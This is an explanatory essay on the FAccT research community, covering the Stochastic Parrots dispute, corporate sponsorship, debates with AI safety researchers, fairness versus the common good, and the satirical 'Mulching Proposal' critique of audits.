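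The two studies of FAccT's papers contain different kinds of positionality statement. The one in *WEIRD FAccTs* lists the authors' sex, countries of origin and research fields. Laufer and colleagues explain which convictions led them to do their study, so a reader can look for places where those convictions may have shaped the findings. A bare list is less useful, and Schroeder and colleagues fear that it invites readers to guess an author's views from stereotypes. *Exploring Positionality in HCI* (2025), a study with 75 participants from human-computer interaction research, found that people often saw the statements as box-ticking.

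### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The community's best-known dispute with a company began over a paper on language models. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had co-written Gender Shades and proposed datasheets, co-led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned about the rush to build larger language models. Training them used a lot of energy. The training text came from the internet, where some groups write far more than others, and there was too much of it for anyone to check or document. The paper also argued that such models string words together by probability without any grasp of meaning, hence "parrots", and that people would mistake their fluent text for understanding. That description is hard to defend as an account of what later models can do, but the concerns about energy and data do not depend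 on it.

Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. The company said the paper had missed the deadline for internal review and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of Google employees and academics signed a protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and first author of the paper on model cards, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

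FAccT published the paper in March 2021 and suspended Google's sponsorship the same month. Young and colleagues regard Google's conduct as an attempt to censor research that was bad for its business. Google's objections may have been sincere, since reviewers often raise similar points, but Google, unlike a conference reviewer, had the power to dismiss the author. The episode showed that a company can employ critical researchers, let them publish for years and still intervene when the subject is its main product.

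### The charge of corporate capture

Young and colleagues think the problem goes well beyond Google. They argue that technology companies have made the conference serve their interests by funding it and employing many of its members, which they call *corporate capture*. They do not claim that the companies dictate results. They compare FAccT with medicine, where reviews of many clinical trials have found that studies funded by drug companies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do, even when the methods are sound. Sponsors can get this result by choosing convenient questions, interpreting the data generously or leaving unfavourable results unpublished. Tobacco companies funded respectable research on heredity and cancer that drew attention away from smoking.

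Their main example is the 2021 paper *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, which reports a cooperative audit of Pymetrics. The company's software gives job applicants short tests and scores them by how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics paid Christo Wilson's team at Northeastern University, gave the team access to source code and agreed with them on what the audit would examine. The auditors confirmed that the software met the four-fifths rule, as the company had claimed. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Wilson sat on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper.

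Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They also object that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness, even though software can meet the four-fifths rule without measuring anything that matters for the job. Reviewers may not have known about the payment, because they judge papers without seeing the authors' names and FAccT did not then require a full funding statement during review.

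The auditors defend their work in the paper, where they disclose the payment, the limits on their task and the company's part in the writing. They describe the work as done at arm's length and say that Pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion of the manuscript but did not materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that Pymetrics altered the results, for which Young and colleagues offer no evidence. It answers the charge about the question less well, because an honest test of a narrow claim can still give a company better publicity than it deserves. Pymetrics did advertise its software as independently audited. But Young and colleagues date the company page they cite to May 2020, ten months before the conference, so the page is not evidence that Pymetrics used FAccT's approval. They also disclose their own social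 tie to the founder of a Pymetrics competitor.

Their wider argument depends mostly on the comparison with medicine. Nobody has yet measured whether company-funded papers at FAccT favour their sponsors, as researchers have done for drug trials. There is also evidence that company money has sometimes helped critics. At the 2020 conference in Barcelona, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair where groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition ran stalls and workshops. Young and colleagues call the fair FAccT's most successful event for activists, but say it also made Google look radical.

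They recommend creating a public register of research funding across computing and inviting far more activists and advocates to speak. They also want open debates in the main programme, because they think publishing company-funded and critical papers side by side makes the community appear to agree when it does not.

### Who pays for the conference

FAccT spent $786,500 in 2022, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). Sponsors covered $365,000 of this, 71 per cent of which came from companies. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each. Registration fees brought in $187,000, less than the combined cost of the venue, the streaming and the ACM's fee.

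The conference would have lost about $260,000 by giving up the companies' money. That year it spent $270,000 on travel and accessibility grants, a community keynote and bringing in scholars under its diversity programme. It could not easily have made up the difference through registration fees without keeping out the people the grants were meant to help. Barocas and Hildebrandt add that foundations are less independent than they look, since many are funded by fortunes made in industry, and that an academic conference asking them for more money may divert it from campaign groups.

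Barocas and Hildebrandt list six risks of sponsorship, including a distorted research agenda and the legitimacy that a sponsor gains. They also show how hard it is for the community to judge its sponsors. The Steering Committee votes on sponsors, and 18 of its 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor such events. Seven of those ties were to Microsoft, including that of Barocas, who works for Microsoft Research and discloses this in the review. In 2022 the committee rejected Google and Meta but accepted DeepMind, although Google and DeepMind had the same owner. Barocas and Hildebrandt concede that the committee may be turning away whichever companies have had recent bad publicity.

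The committee adopted many of their proposals in October 2023. Under ACM FAccT's by-laws, organisers should now aim to get no more than 20 per cent of sponsorship from any one source, and should publish how much each sponsor gave. The Executive Committee may not appoint a second member who works for a business, and members of both committees must disclose their employers, funding and financial interests. The by-laws do not limit the share of sponsorship from industry as a whole.

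Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors pay into a general fund and have no say over papers, speakers or prizes. For $75,000, a sponsor gets its logo at the venue, up to eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. If two members of the Steering Committee object to a sponsor, the committee votes and rejects the sponsor only if a majority opposes it. The policy states that accepting a sponsor's money does not imply endorsement.

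These rules deal well with direct interference, but less well with the influence that worries Young and colleagues, which comes from careers and friendships as much as from gifts. The limit on company employees applies only to the Executive Committee. FAccT's organisers for 2026 include staff of Google, Microsoft Research and eBay, and one of the five chairs of CRAFT, the part of the programme meant for criticism, works for Meta. Excluding these employees would remove a source of bias, but also some of the few researchers who know how these companies build their systems.

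### What members agree on

In 2025, Dudy, Simson and Long asked members for their views on these issues using Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but cannot reply to each other (*Taking Stock at FAccT*, 2026). Six people at a CRAFT session in June wrote the first 33 statements. By 1 August, 128 participants had voted on 59 statements. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

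| Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set prices by the income level of attendees' countries | 68 | 14 | 19 |
| Hold local meetings for people who cannot get a visa | 71 | 0 | 29 |
| End financial support for attendees, to need fewer sponsors | 3 | 72 | 25 |
| Take only as much industry money as the conference needs to operate | 38 | 28 | 35 |
| Refuse sponsorship from big companies | 34 | 43 | 23 |
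| Invite more people from industry, but give them no platform | 43 | 17 | 40 |
| Help create other forms of solidarity, such as mutual aid | 44 | 20 | 36 |
| Engage in real participatory design | 48 | 13 | 40 |

Participants agreed most about openness and access. Eighty-nine per cent wanted FAccT to be an open and welcoming community, and 59 per cent thought its content and attendees centred on the United States. They were much less sure about industry and about what the conference should do beyond research. Most wanted to keep the grants, but about a third wanted to refuse the big companies that help to pay for them, which helps to explain why the argument over sponsors is so persistent (third and fifth rows).

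Dudy and colleagues had seen an attendee receive a standing ovation for criticising corporate funding at the conference's town hall that summer. In the anonymous vote, however, more people opposed a ban than supported one. The ovation may have made opposition to the companies look more widespread than it was, because public meetings favour confident speakers and people who disagree with an ovation tend to keep quiet.

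The vote also did not cover the whole community. The participants were volunteers, equal in number to about 6.5 per cent of the members of FAccT's main online chat channel, and someone with two devices could vote twice. Only nine people came back to vote on later statements, so the early ones got far more votes. Some statements were also poorly worded. Dudy and colleagues report that 72 per cent wanted FAccT to scrutinise the prominence of corporate papers, but the same statement included a call for more attention to people outside the United States and Europe, and participants could not vote on the two separately.

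### The dispute over present and future harms

Industry money also comes up in the community's argument with AI safety researchers, some of whom work for the same companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in support. Within days DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The statement objected to the letter, saying that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. It called for regulators to require transparency and accountability and to prevent the exploitation of workers. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) supported the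 statement and called for rights-based government regulation instead of more industry self-regulation.

In May, leading AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, FAccT's Executive Committee and more than 250 members signed a statement of their own. They said that the community's research already shows how to design, audit or resist AI systems, and asked policymakers to make full use of these tools. Their statement does not mention extinction. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that the signatories included Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both worked on AI policy in the White House.

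One argument for putting present harms first is that there is evidence to measure them, which is not true of harms from machines that do not exist. Investigators can count the defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated higher risk, for example. Another argument is that if people talk of AI as a force that might escape control, they may stop asking who chose to deploy a bad hiring program. Critics add that companies benefit from such talk because it makes their products sound powerful and directs regulators' attention towards the future.

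Safety researchers reply that some harms have to be prevented before there is any record of them. Companies could fix face-analysis software after auditors found errors in the released version, but a highly capable system that escaped human control might be impossible to fix. On this view, even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a large effort to prevent it, and FAccT's rule against purely hypothetical problems would exclude some of the most important work. Many safety researchers also deny that fairness and safety compete, since a hiring program that learns to discriminate and an agent that pursues the wrong goal both do something their designers did not intend.

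Experiments can partly test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But the study did not examine how legislators spend their time or how funders divide their money, where the two causes may compete.

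The line between present and future harms has also become harder to draw. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) brought one of the safety researchers' main subjects to FAccT. They discussed systems that pursue goals, plan ahead and act on the world with little instruction, and stressed that people remain responsible for what such systems do. They had to anticipate the harms of these systems, which are now in common use.

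The two groups still mostly work apart. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the groups. Researchers tend to write with people in their own specialism, so the first figure alone does not prove hostility. The second suggests that contact depends on a few people and could easily shrink.

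Some members are trying to widen the community. ACM FAccT's list of social events for Montréal in June 2026 included an evening for its members to meet the city's AI safety researchers. That evening overlapped with a gathering on the political economy of computing, which invited people to "meet comrades, and contemplate class struggle".

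## How do these goals differ from the common good?

Fairness, accountability and transparency are narrower goals than the *common good*, which means what benefits a society as a whole. An employer can test whether its software selects men and women at the same rate, but nobody has a comparable test for whether hiring by software is good for the country. In *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018), Bettina Berendt, a computer scientist then on the steering committee of FAT*, called the goals of FAT/ML "quite distinct from (or at least much more specific than)" the common good. Yet in the same paper she names fairness, transparency and accountability among the things that work on any social problem requires, which would make them part of how a society pursues its common good.

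### What political philosophers mean by it

In everyday politics, the common good is what members of a community provide for one another because they owe it to one another to care for certain shared interests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* (Waheed Hussain, revised with Margaret Kohn in 2024). Its examples include roads, courts, public schools, clean air and freedom of speech. The term covers both such facilities and the interests they serve, so a public library and the interest in learning are both part of the common good.

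Philosophers disagree about which interests make up the common good. Aristotle thought that citizens share an interest in living the best kind of life together. John Rawls thought that they share an interest in equal basic liberties and a fair opportunity to reach the more attractive positions in society. On Rawls's view, hiring software that rejects qualified women harms an interest that all citizens share, including the men who get the jobs.

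Most philosophers in this tradition also care about motives. If a country's judges always ruled correctly, but only because they were well paid and closely watched, these philosophers would say that the country lacked something, because none of its judges cared about the rule of law. Similarly, a company that repairs a biased classifier only to avoid a lawsuit meets a fairness requirement without any concern for the common good. No measure of fairness takes motives into account, and most rejected applicants would probably not mind that.

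Berendt distinguishes *substantive* from *procedural* accounts of the common good. A substantive account lists what is good for everybody, such as health or safety. A procedural account describes a suitable way for people to decide together what belongs on the list. Berendt considers purely substantive accounts a problem because somebody has to write the list, and the dictatorships of the twentieth century all claimed to serve some common good. But a procedure needs some fixed content too, or a majority could vote to abolish voting. Some constitutions therefore contain clauses that no majority can remove, and some philosophers require the people who deliberate to recognise one another as equals.

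The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates *communal* from *distributive* accounts of the common good, using the example of a country changing its trade rules. On a communal account, steelworkers and farmers should set aside what the change would do to their own industries and ask what they need as citizens, such as national security or a productive economy. A distributive account starts from the two groups' competing claims and adds a principle for settling them. The best-known candidate is Rawls's difference principle, which allows only inequalities that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls wanted citizens to argue from their common interests where they could, and to use the difference principle mainly where those interests did not settle the question.

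Group measures of fairness are closer to distributive thinking. In the loan example, they compare 100 applicants from group A with 100 from group B. They leave out residents who never apply and anything both groups need in common, such as a credit system that does not push the whole town into debt.

### Total welfare, public interest and social good

*Total welfare* is the sum of how well everybody's life goes. To see how it differs from the common good, suppose a city can afford only one way of distributing naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Equal numbers of people are at risk in the city's north and south.

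| | Deaths prevented in the north | Deaths prevented in the south | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through pharmacies | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Through outreach workers | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Someone who only adds up lives will choose the pharmacies. But if residents owe one another care for their shared interest in staying alive, people in the south can object that this plan almost leaves them out. Their objection does not settle the matter, because ten more people would die under the other plan.

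Welfare theories differ from the common good more deeply in their standpoint than in how they distribute benefits, since some of them also give extra weight to the worst off. They start from an impartial standpoint, and in principle they can require parents to harm their own child for a slightly larger benefit to strangers. The common good belongs to people who stand in a particular relationship, such as the citizens of one country, so it is easy to forget outsiders. Berendt mentions Colombians who live with the violence of the drug cartels and complain that cocaine users in the West never consider them.

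The *public interest* often means the same as the common good. Züger, State and Winter (2026) report in *Impact Matters!* that one theorist tries to separate them. On this view, a higher political authority determines what belongs to the common good, while the public interest in a democracy is what is really good for the people as the people themselves interpret it. The distinction fits only some accounts of the common good, because on a procedural account the people also decide what the common good is.

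*Social good* is mostly a label for projects. Since 2013, the Data Science for Social Good programme has brought students together with governments and nonprofits to work on education, health, energy and transport. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on AI for social good in 2017. That year, a United Nations agency also started the AI for Good Global Summit, which takes its aims from the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals. An essay from the AI Now Institute cites a count of 214 "responsible AI" initiatives, led by companies, governments, charities and universities.

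Berendt found that these initiatives describe social good by subject and partner instead of defining it. In all of them, the people who benefit usually do not pay, so there is no market price to measure what the work is worth. A project can qualify as social good by helping one group, such as poultry farmers in Africa, while the common good has to include everybody in the community. The label is also loose enough that a better way to diagnose a disease might count as social good in itself, or only once people who cannot afford a doctor can get it.

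### What Berendt's remark means

Berendt makes the remark about FAT/ML while deciding which initiatives to examine. She sets aside research on fairness and privacy, and her own projects on privacy and on diversity in the media, because their goals are too specific for a paper about the common good. She gives no further argument. The remark combines two claims. If the goals are distinct from the common good, a society might achieve either without the other, but if they are only more specific, they may be parts of it.

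Later in the paper she calls the FAT/ML conferences a branch of AI for social good. She also includes a table contrasting two ways of working, roughly as follows:

| | Solving an engineering problem | Dealing with a social problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Well defined | Often a dilemma that people keep renegotiating |
| Method | May be a black box | Requires fairness, transparency and accountability |
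| Parts | Separate | Usually dependent on one another |
| Delegation | Possible in full | At least some participation required |
| Result | A solution | Sometimes only a way of coping |

Here the three values describe how to work on a social problem, whatever the goal. These passages do not contradict each other outright, but they suggest different relations between the values and the common good. The city's choice about naloxone shows why the difference matters.

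The values could be parts of the common good. Berendt follows Hussain in counting basic rights among its elements, and freedom from discrimination is usually one of those rights. In that case, the values are "much more specific" than the common good, but calling them "quite distinct" from it is too strong. The city would weigh equal protection for the south against ten lives, and might reasonably choose the pharmacies.

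These goals could also be *limits* on how a society may pursue the common good. The city would then have to reject the pharmacies if the plan discriminated against the south, however many lives it would save. Such limits protect minorities from a majority that mistakes its own interest for everyone's, but they can also prevent a city from saving lives.

These goals could instead be *conditions* for deciding what the common good is. Residents need to know what each plan would do, somebody has to be accountable for the figures, and people in the south must count as equals in the discussion. Once the city has met these conditions, it could legitimately choose either plan.

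In discrimination law, the ban on disparate treatment works much like a limit on how the common good may be pursued. The rule on disparate impact treats non-discrimination more like one part of the common good, because a court weighs the disparity against business necessity. Transparency and accountability make most sense as conditions for pursuing the common good. Applicants and regulators need a lender's documentation to argue about what the lender does, but few people want it for its own sake.

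As conditions, however, the three values are incomplete. The city could publish both plans, answer every question about them and treat north and south alike, without ever asking residents whether naloxone was what they needed most. Berendt lists participation separately from the three values. Züger and colleagues use five criteria for AI in the public interest:

- a public argument for why the project uses AI at all, and why it works better than the alternatives
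- equity, both in the system's purpose and in its design
- a real chance for the people affected to influence the design and governance
- technical safeguards, such as good data and security
- openness to checks by outsiders

FAT/ML shares the common good's concern with equity and outside checks. The common good also involves justifying a project publicly and giving people a chance to influence it, which go beyond fairness, accountability and transparency. An organisation can meet all three of those goals without having shown that anyone should want its system. However, many people at FAccT now study participation or ask whether a system should be built at all.

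### Which drug problem?

Berendt mainly argues that good intentions are not enough, because a project can go wrong before anyone writes a program. She asks four questions about any system meant to serve the common good: what the problem is, who defines it, what role knowledge plays, and what side effects may follow. To avoid criticising a particular team, she illustrates the questions with an invented composite of projects about drugs.

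She lists seven versions of "the drug problem". The table gives five of them, with a possible response and system for each.

| The problem | A response | What a system might do |
|---|---|---|
| People sell drugs | Arrest dealers | Recommend where the police should patrol |
| People use drugs | Discourage use | Look for signs of drug use on social media |
| Users commit crimes | Prescribe methadone, so that they need not steal | Predict demand for treatment places |
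| Users become ill or homeless | Provide care and housing | Find people who may soon lose their homes |
| Users die early | Hand out naloxone | Work out when overdoses are most likely |

Another version of the drug problem is that *certain* people use drugs, such as poor or black people. Berendt cites critics who think this view shaped American laws that punished crack cocaine far more heavily than powder cocaine, which was more common among affluent white users. The last version, held by some users, is that there aren't enough drugs.

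Fairness measures apply after somebody has chosen which problem a system will address. A team could adjust the patrol system until its errors were equal across neighbourhoods, publish a model card and appoint an official to answer for it. The city would then have a fairer way to decide where to arrest dealers. But if its residents cared most about overdoses, the city would have bought the wrong system, and nobody would have learned that from this work.

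Berendt thinks engineers are especially likely to miss this. Before they can start work, they have to restate a difficulty as a move from an unwanted state to a wanted one. This involves choices that are hard to justify formally, and people soon forget that they could have chosen otherwise. She suggests talking about a "task", such as deciding where to patrol, instead of a problem and its solution.

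Who defines the problem depends partly on who can make themselves heard. Prisoners who use drugs know a great deal about overdoses but have little influence over software. Consulting them may not help if the designers keep only the answers that fit the system they already planned to build.

One side of the question about knowledge is that a phrase such as "war on drugs" already suggests who the enemy is, and a program trained on the resulting arrests can reinforce that picture. Another is that people overrate information. Most addicts already know that drugs are bad for them, so an app telling them this may change little. Berendt's best example is a study by Sheila Bird and colleagues in Scotland, which showed that many addicts died of overdoses soon after leaving prison, when a period without drugs had made them more vulnerable. The response was to hand out naloxone kits with basic instructions,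 and deaths fell significantly. The study compared the years before and after the programme, so other changes may have contributed. Still, the data analysts did something useful in the background, without building a tool for anyone.

More knowledge can also cause harm, so Berendt recommends collecting only what the task requires. If researchers search social media for drug users, a leak could ruin people's reputations, and advertisers could exploit their addictions. Side effects can build up over time, as when police patrols lead to arrests and the arrest records are used to justify more patrols. An app that helps someone control their drug use might lead them to use their phone compulsively.

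### The survey of 99 contributions

To find out whether researchers were already asking these questions, Berendt examined the latest editions of four events on AI or data science for good. She included all contributions that the organisers had linked on their websites or published in proceedings, except for one conference, where she used only the three relevant tracks. This gave her 24 contributions from the Data Science for Social Good Conference, four from the SoGood workshop, 15 from the 2017 AAAI symposium and 56 from the second AI for Good Global Summit. Health was the most common subject.

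Berendt gives no exact number but reports that the vast majority of contributions worked with one social goal and one computational goal. The contributors generally did not try to frame the social problem in other ways or discuss whether it could lead to a different computing task. Most took the problem from a partner outside the university, such as a city council or health agency, which usually also supplied the data. Only one contribution described an explicit process in which several stakeholder groups helped formulate the computing problem, and one other mentioned that its partners had followed such a process. Only one contribution considered how its analysis and the policies based on it might affect each other over time.

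Work on fairness did comparatively well. Two contributions started from people's disagreement about what "fair" means and built their models around it. Berendt also notes that most research on feedback and other side effects came from the literature on fairness and non-discrimination. Having a specific goal apparently did not stop these researchers from asking broader questions, and it may have helped to have a definition to argue about.

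The survey is better evidence of what researchers publish than of what they think. Many of the contributions were slides or short abstracts, and even long papers tend to leave out alternatives the team considered and dropped. Berendt calls the study exploratory and says future work should use more coders and a codebook. She also points out that a project for one group has less need to consult everybody than a project for the common good. The events took place in 2017 and 2018, so practice may have changed since.

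### Attacking a design to improve it

Berendt's remedy comes from computer security. In a *penetration test*, or pen test, a company authorises people to attack its computer system and report the weaknesses they find. No system is completely secure, so the purpose is to improve the system rather than to pass the test.

In *ethics pen-testing*, people other than the designers challenge the claim that a design contributes to the common good. The testers use the four questions and should include representatives of the affected groups. For the patrol system, a former prisoner might ask why the city predicts drug sales instead of overdoses, and a privacy lawyer might ask who could get hold of the data. An algorithmic audit compares a system with a stated standard, but these testers can also reject the standard.

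Ethics testers and designers may disagree about whether a system is broken, which is the main difficulty with Berendt's proposal. A company and its security testers agree on what a break-in is, but an ethics tester may call a system broken because it fails to serve a goal that the designers don't share. When Berendt presented the idea, people often warned her that designers would find the testers nagging and feel that their good intentions were under attack. She had no trial of the method to report, and invited others to test it on real cases. The proposal also gives the testers no power to stop a project, so a designer could listen to them without changing anything.

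### The case for specific goals

People can test whether a system meets a specific goal. ProPublica's reporters needed only public records to calculate the false positive rates of COMPAS, and anyone could repeat the calculation. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, could respond with its own figures. If Northpointe had instead claimed that COMPAS served the common good, arrest data could not have refuted the claim.

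Specific goals are also easier to enforce. New York City can require an employer to publish impact ratios, even if it has done so badly. A law requiring employers to hire for the common good would leave each judge to decide what that meant. Enforcing a broad goal is possible, since courts and public authorities already use the idea of the public interest, as Züger and colleagues point out. But companies would find it much harder to know in advance what they had to do.

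Vague goals are useful to people who already have power. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) complains that data scientists talk about social good without defining it. At the time, searching for the term on Wikipedia led to the article about the common good. Green makes an exception for Mechanism Design for Social Good, the initiative behind EAAMO, because it stated a specific aim of widening access to opportunity. Elsewhere, "social good" covered both work to hold the police accountable and work to help them classify crimes.

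Green's main example is a centre at the University of Southern California that promoted AI for social good. One of its projects began with discussions of terrorist groups such as ISIS but soon turned to street gangs. The project's only publication was a paper on classifying gang crimes in Los Angeles, which relied on police data that critics consider badly biased. Many residents of the neighbourhoods involved would call this work harmful. Green argues that undefined terms let those in power present their own judgements of what is good as neutral facts. VentureBeat's *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) similarly criticises Facebook, Google and Microsoft for advertising projects under the label without justifying it. At a workshop in December 2019, the researchers who organised the panel *Towards a Social Good?* wanted speakers to argue about who defines the term.

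Specific goals can serve as cover too. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green warns that a narrow idea of fairness often "provides cover" for algorithms that make oppression worse. But a specific goal is easier to challenge than the common good. When an employer advertises that its software passes the four-fifths rule, critics can at least check the ratio and say what it leaves out.

Many philosophers and social scientists doubt that a single idea of the common good can suit a society whose members have different religions and ways of life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who disagree about how to live may still agree that a lender should not refuse someone for being black. But they may disagree about other questions of fairness, such as separate thresholds or disparate impact, just as they disagree about the common good.

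### The case against them

Choosing a specific goal can settle the most important question before anyone has considered it. In a talk at the same workshop, *"Good" isn't good enough*, Green compared computer scientists' approach to social problems to a *greedy algorithm*, a program that always takes the step that brings the largest immediate improvement. Such a program can miss a better solution, just as a hiker who only walks uphill stops at the top of the nearest hill even if there is a mountain across the valley.

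Green uses bail to develop the comparison. Many American courts make defendants pay to stay out of jail until their trial, which keeps poor people locked up. One reform replaces the payment with a risk score. Another ends cash bail and stops jailing people before trial. Both improve on the old system, but the first keeps pretrial detention and changes only how courts choose whom to detain. In 2018 more than 100 advocacy groups called for courts to release most defendants without using such scores. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted the scores for years, withdrew its support. Measuring a risk score's fairness helps compare it with other scores but does not show whether courts should detain fewer people.

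The hiker comparison makes bold reform look easier than it is, because reformers cannot be sure that a large change will lead to something better. Small changes are also often easier to reverse. Green accepts that the best arrangement may be impossible to define, and does not ask everybody to adopt one idea of the good. He wants data scientists to say what kind of society they are working towards, and to compare a proposed system with other reforms as well as with the present. Those are good reasons to argue about goals before choosing a measure, but not to do without the measure afterwards.

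Specific goals can also leave out what people have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary country where all schools are businesses and parents shop for the best education at the lowest price. Everyone there looks after a particular child or school rather than education as something the whole country shares. An audit could show that black and white pupils get places at the same rate without showing whether the schools are any good.

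Hiring raises a similar problem. In the United States, a person's job largely determines their income and the health care they can get. A perfectly fair hiring program gives every group an equal chance at a job, but it doesn't change how much people lose if they aren't hired. Some philosophers think that citizens owe each other care, and so should not have to compete so fiercely for things like health care. Employers can't settle that question by adjusting their software, but voters and legislators could by separating health insurance from employment.

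### Recent appeals to the common good

When Berendt searched Google for "AI for the Common Good" in August 2018, she found only three texts. Two were white papers that did not explain what the common good was or how AI could serve it, and the third was a news item about the AI for Good Global Summit. Governments and churches have since taken up this language. In January 2025, the Vatican asked in a note that AI serve the common good, and in February, dozens of countries at the Paris AI summit endorsed a statement promoting AI in the public interest.

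Pope Leo XIV went much further in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, which he signed on 15 May 2026. It places the common good first among five principles of Catholic social teaching. The others are solidarity, social justice, and the ideas that the world's goods are meant for everyone and that decisions should be left to the smallest group able to make them. A later chapter on technology and power discusses responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI. This order comes close to treating transparency as a condition, since the principles come first and the rules for AI follow. Most researchers at FAccT would agree with his claim that "technology is never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who design, pay for, regulate and use it.

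The encyclical's largely substantive account of the common good draws its content from a religious tradition that not everybody shares. It has nevertheless found supporters outside the Church. Three months after its release, McLellan (2026) reported in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that it was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. They may agree on the principle but disagree about what it requires of a particular company, and endorsing the encyclical does not commit them to an answer.

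To make a broad goal more definite, Züger and colleagues worked with nonprofit organisations to develop an audit for projects that claim to use AI for good. Auditors interview the people behind a project about who governs it, how they expect it to bring about change, which data and model it uses, and what social, environmental and economic effects it has. The auditors then rate the answers against a published list of criteria. Because people tend to discuss the public interest of one community at one time, the audit also covers sustainability, to take account of future generations and the rest of the world.

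The auditors do not award a label or certify that a project serves the public interest. Züger and colleagues think no test could do this, because the public has to work out its interest issue by issue. They want to give people something definite to argue about, much as a table of loan approvals gives applicants something to dispute. But the method depends heavily on interviews, so a project that made large claims and refused to be interviewed would be hard to assess.

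## Can a system be fair, accountable and transparent and still do harm?

A system can meet all three values and still do terrible harm. The best-known example is a satirical paper, *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), which imagines a company that turns old people into food and an audit that makes it do so fairly, accountably and transparently. Other researchers have found less obvious problems in lending and medicine, where the fairness requirement itself can leave people worse off. Some critics conclude that researchers should spend less time repairing systems and more time asking whether anyone should build them.

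### The mulching proposal

The invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, wants to solve food shortages and population ageing together. One program searches social media and phone records for people with few social ties. Another uses their photographs to pick out those who seem to be over 60. Drones then carry them to a processing centre, where the company renders them into slurry. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks researchers to audit it.

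To check fairness, the researchers run 900 people through the system. It selects 44.6 per cent of white men who are not transgender, but only 11.2 per cent of African-American women who are not transgender. The engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, and the rates for all 30 combinations of race and gender are now between 41 and 57 per cent. The rate for those white men stays at 44.6 per cent and every other rate rises, so the change makes no group safer.

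For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and a company employee hears the objection. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. If they win, the company offers them another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists every variable the program used and the person's score on each. The company also opens a website where anyone can test the model, and promises not to sue outside auditors.

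The joke contains a serious argument:

1. If fairness, accountability and transparency are enough to make a system acceptable, then any system that has all three is acceptable.
2. The audited mulching system has all three.
3. The mulching system is not acceptable.
4. So the three values are not enough.

The argument is valid and nobody will dispute its third premise, but the second is doubtful. The audit compared races and genders but ignored age, even though the company selects people because they are old. Even across races and genders, the group least likely to escape selection has only 73 per cent of the chance of the group most likely to escape, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The appeals are also inadequate, because the employee who hears them has ten seconds to listen and cannot penalise the company, whereas a forum in Bovens's sense could.

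These faults are easy to repair without stopping the killing. Suppose the company chooses its victims by a public lottery among all adults, and an independent tribunal frees anyone picked against the rules. The system would then be fair, transparent and accountable, but the killings would still be murder. A tribunal that could also consider whether the killing is lawful would shut the company down, but it would be applying the law on murder, which is not one of the three values.

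The argument therefore shows that the three values are not sufficient, but not that researchers should give them up. A fair trial under an unjust law can end in an unjust punishment, but that is no reason to make trials unfair. It is also hard to find researchers who claim the three values are sufficient. The internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed, for example, allows for cancelling a product. The satire applies better to organisations that treat a passed audit as permission to go ahead.

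Keyes and colleagues also make a criticism that this logic does not address. Near the end, they say critics might accuse their fictional selves of accepting the company's priorities, treating ethics as a checklist, and giving the company a scientific stamp of approval. Researchers can do all of that without believing that the three values are sufficient. Young and colleagues later objected to the Pymetrics audit on similar grounds.

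### When a community chooses the harm

One answer to the satire, in line with procedural accounts of the common good, is that the company never asked the public what it wanted. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a second satire by a team that includes two of the original three authors, takes up this answer. It presents ValueMulch, a product that uses language models to choose whom to mulch according to each community's values. It mocks *pluralistic alignment*, research that aims to make AI systems reflect people's differing values instead of a single set.

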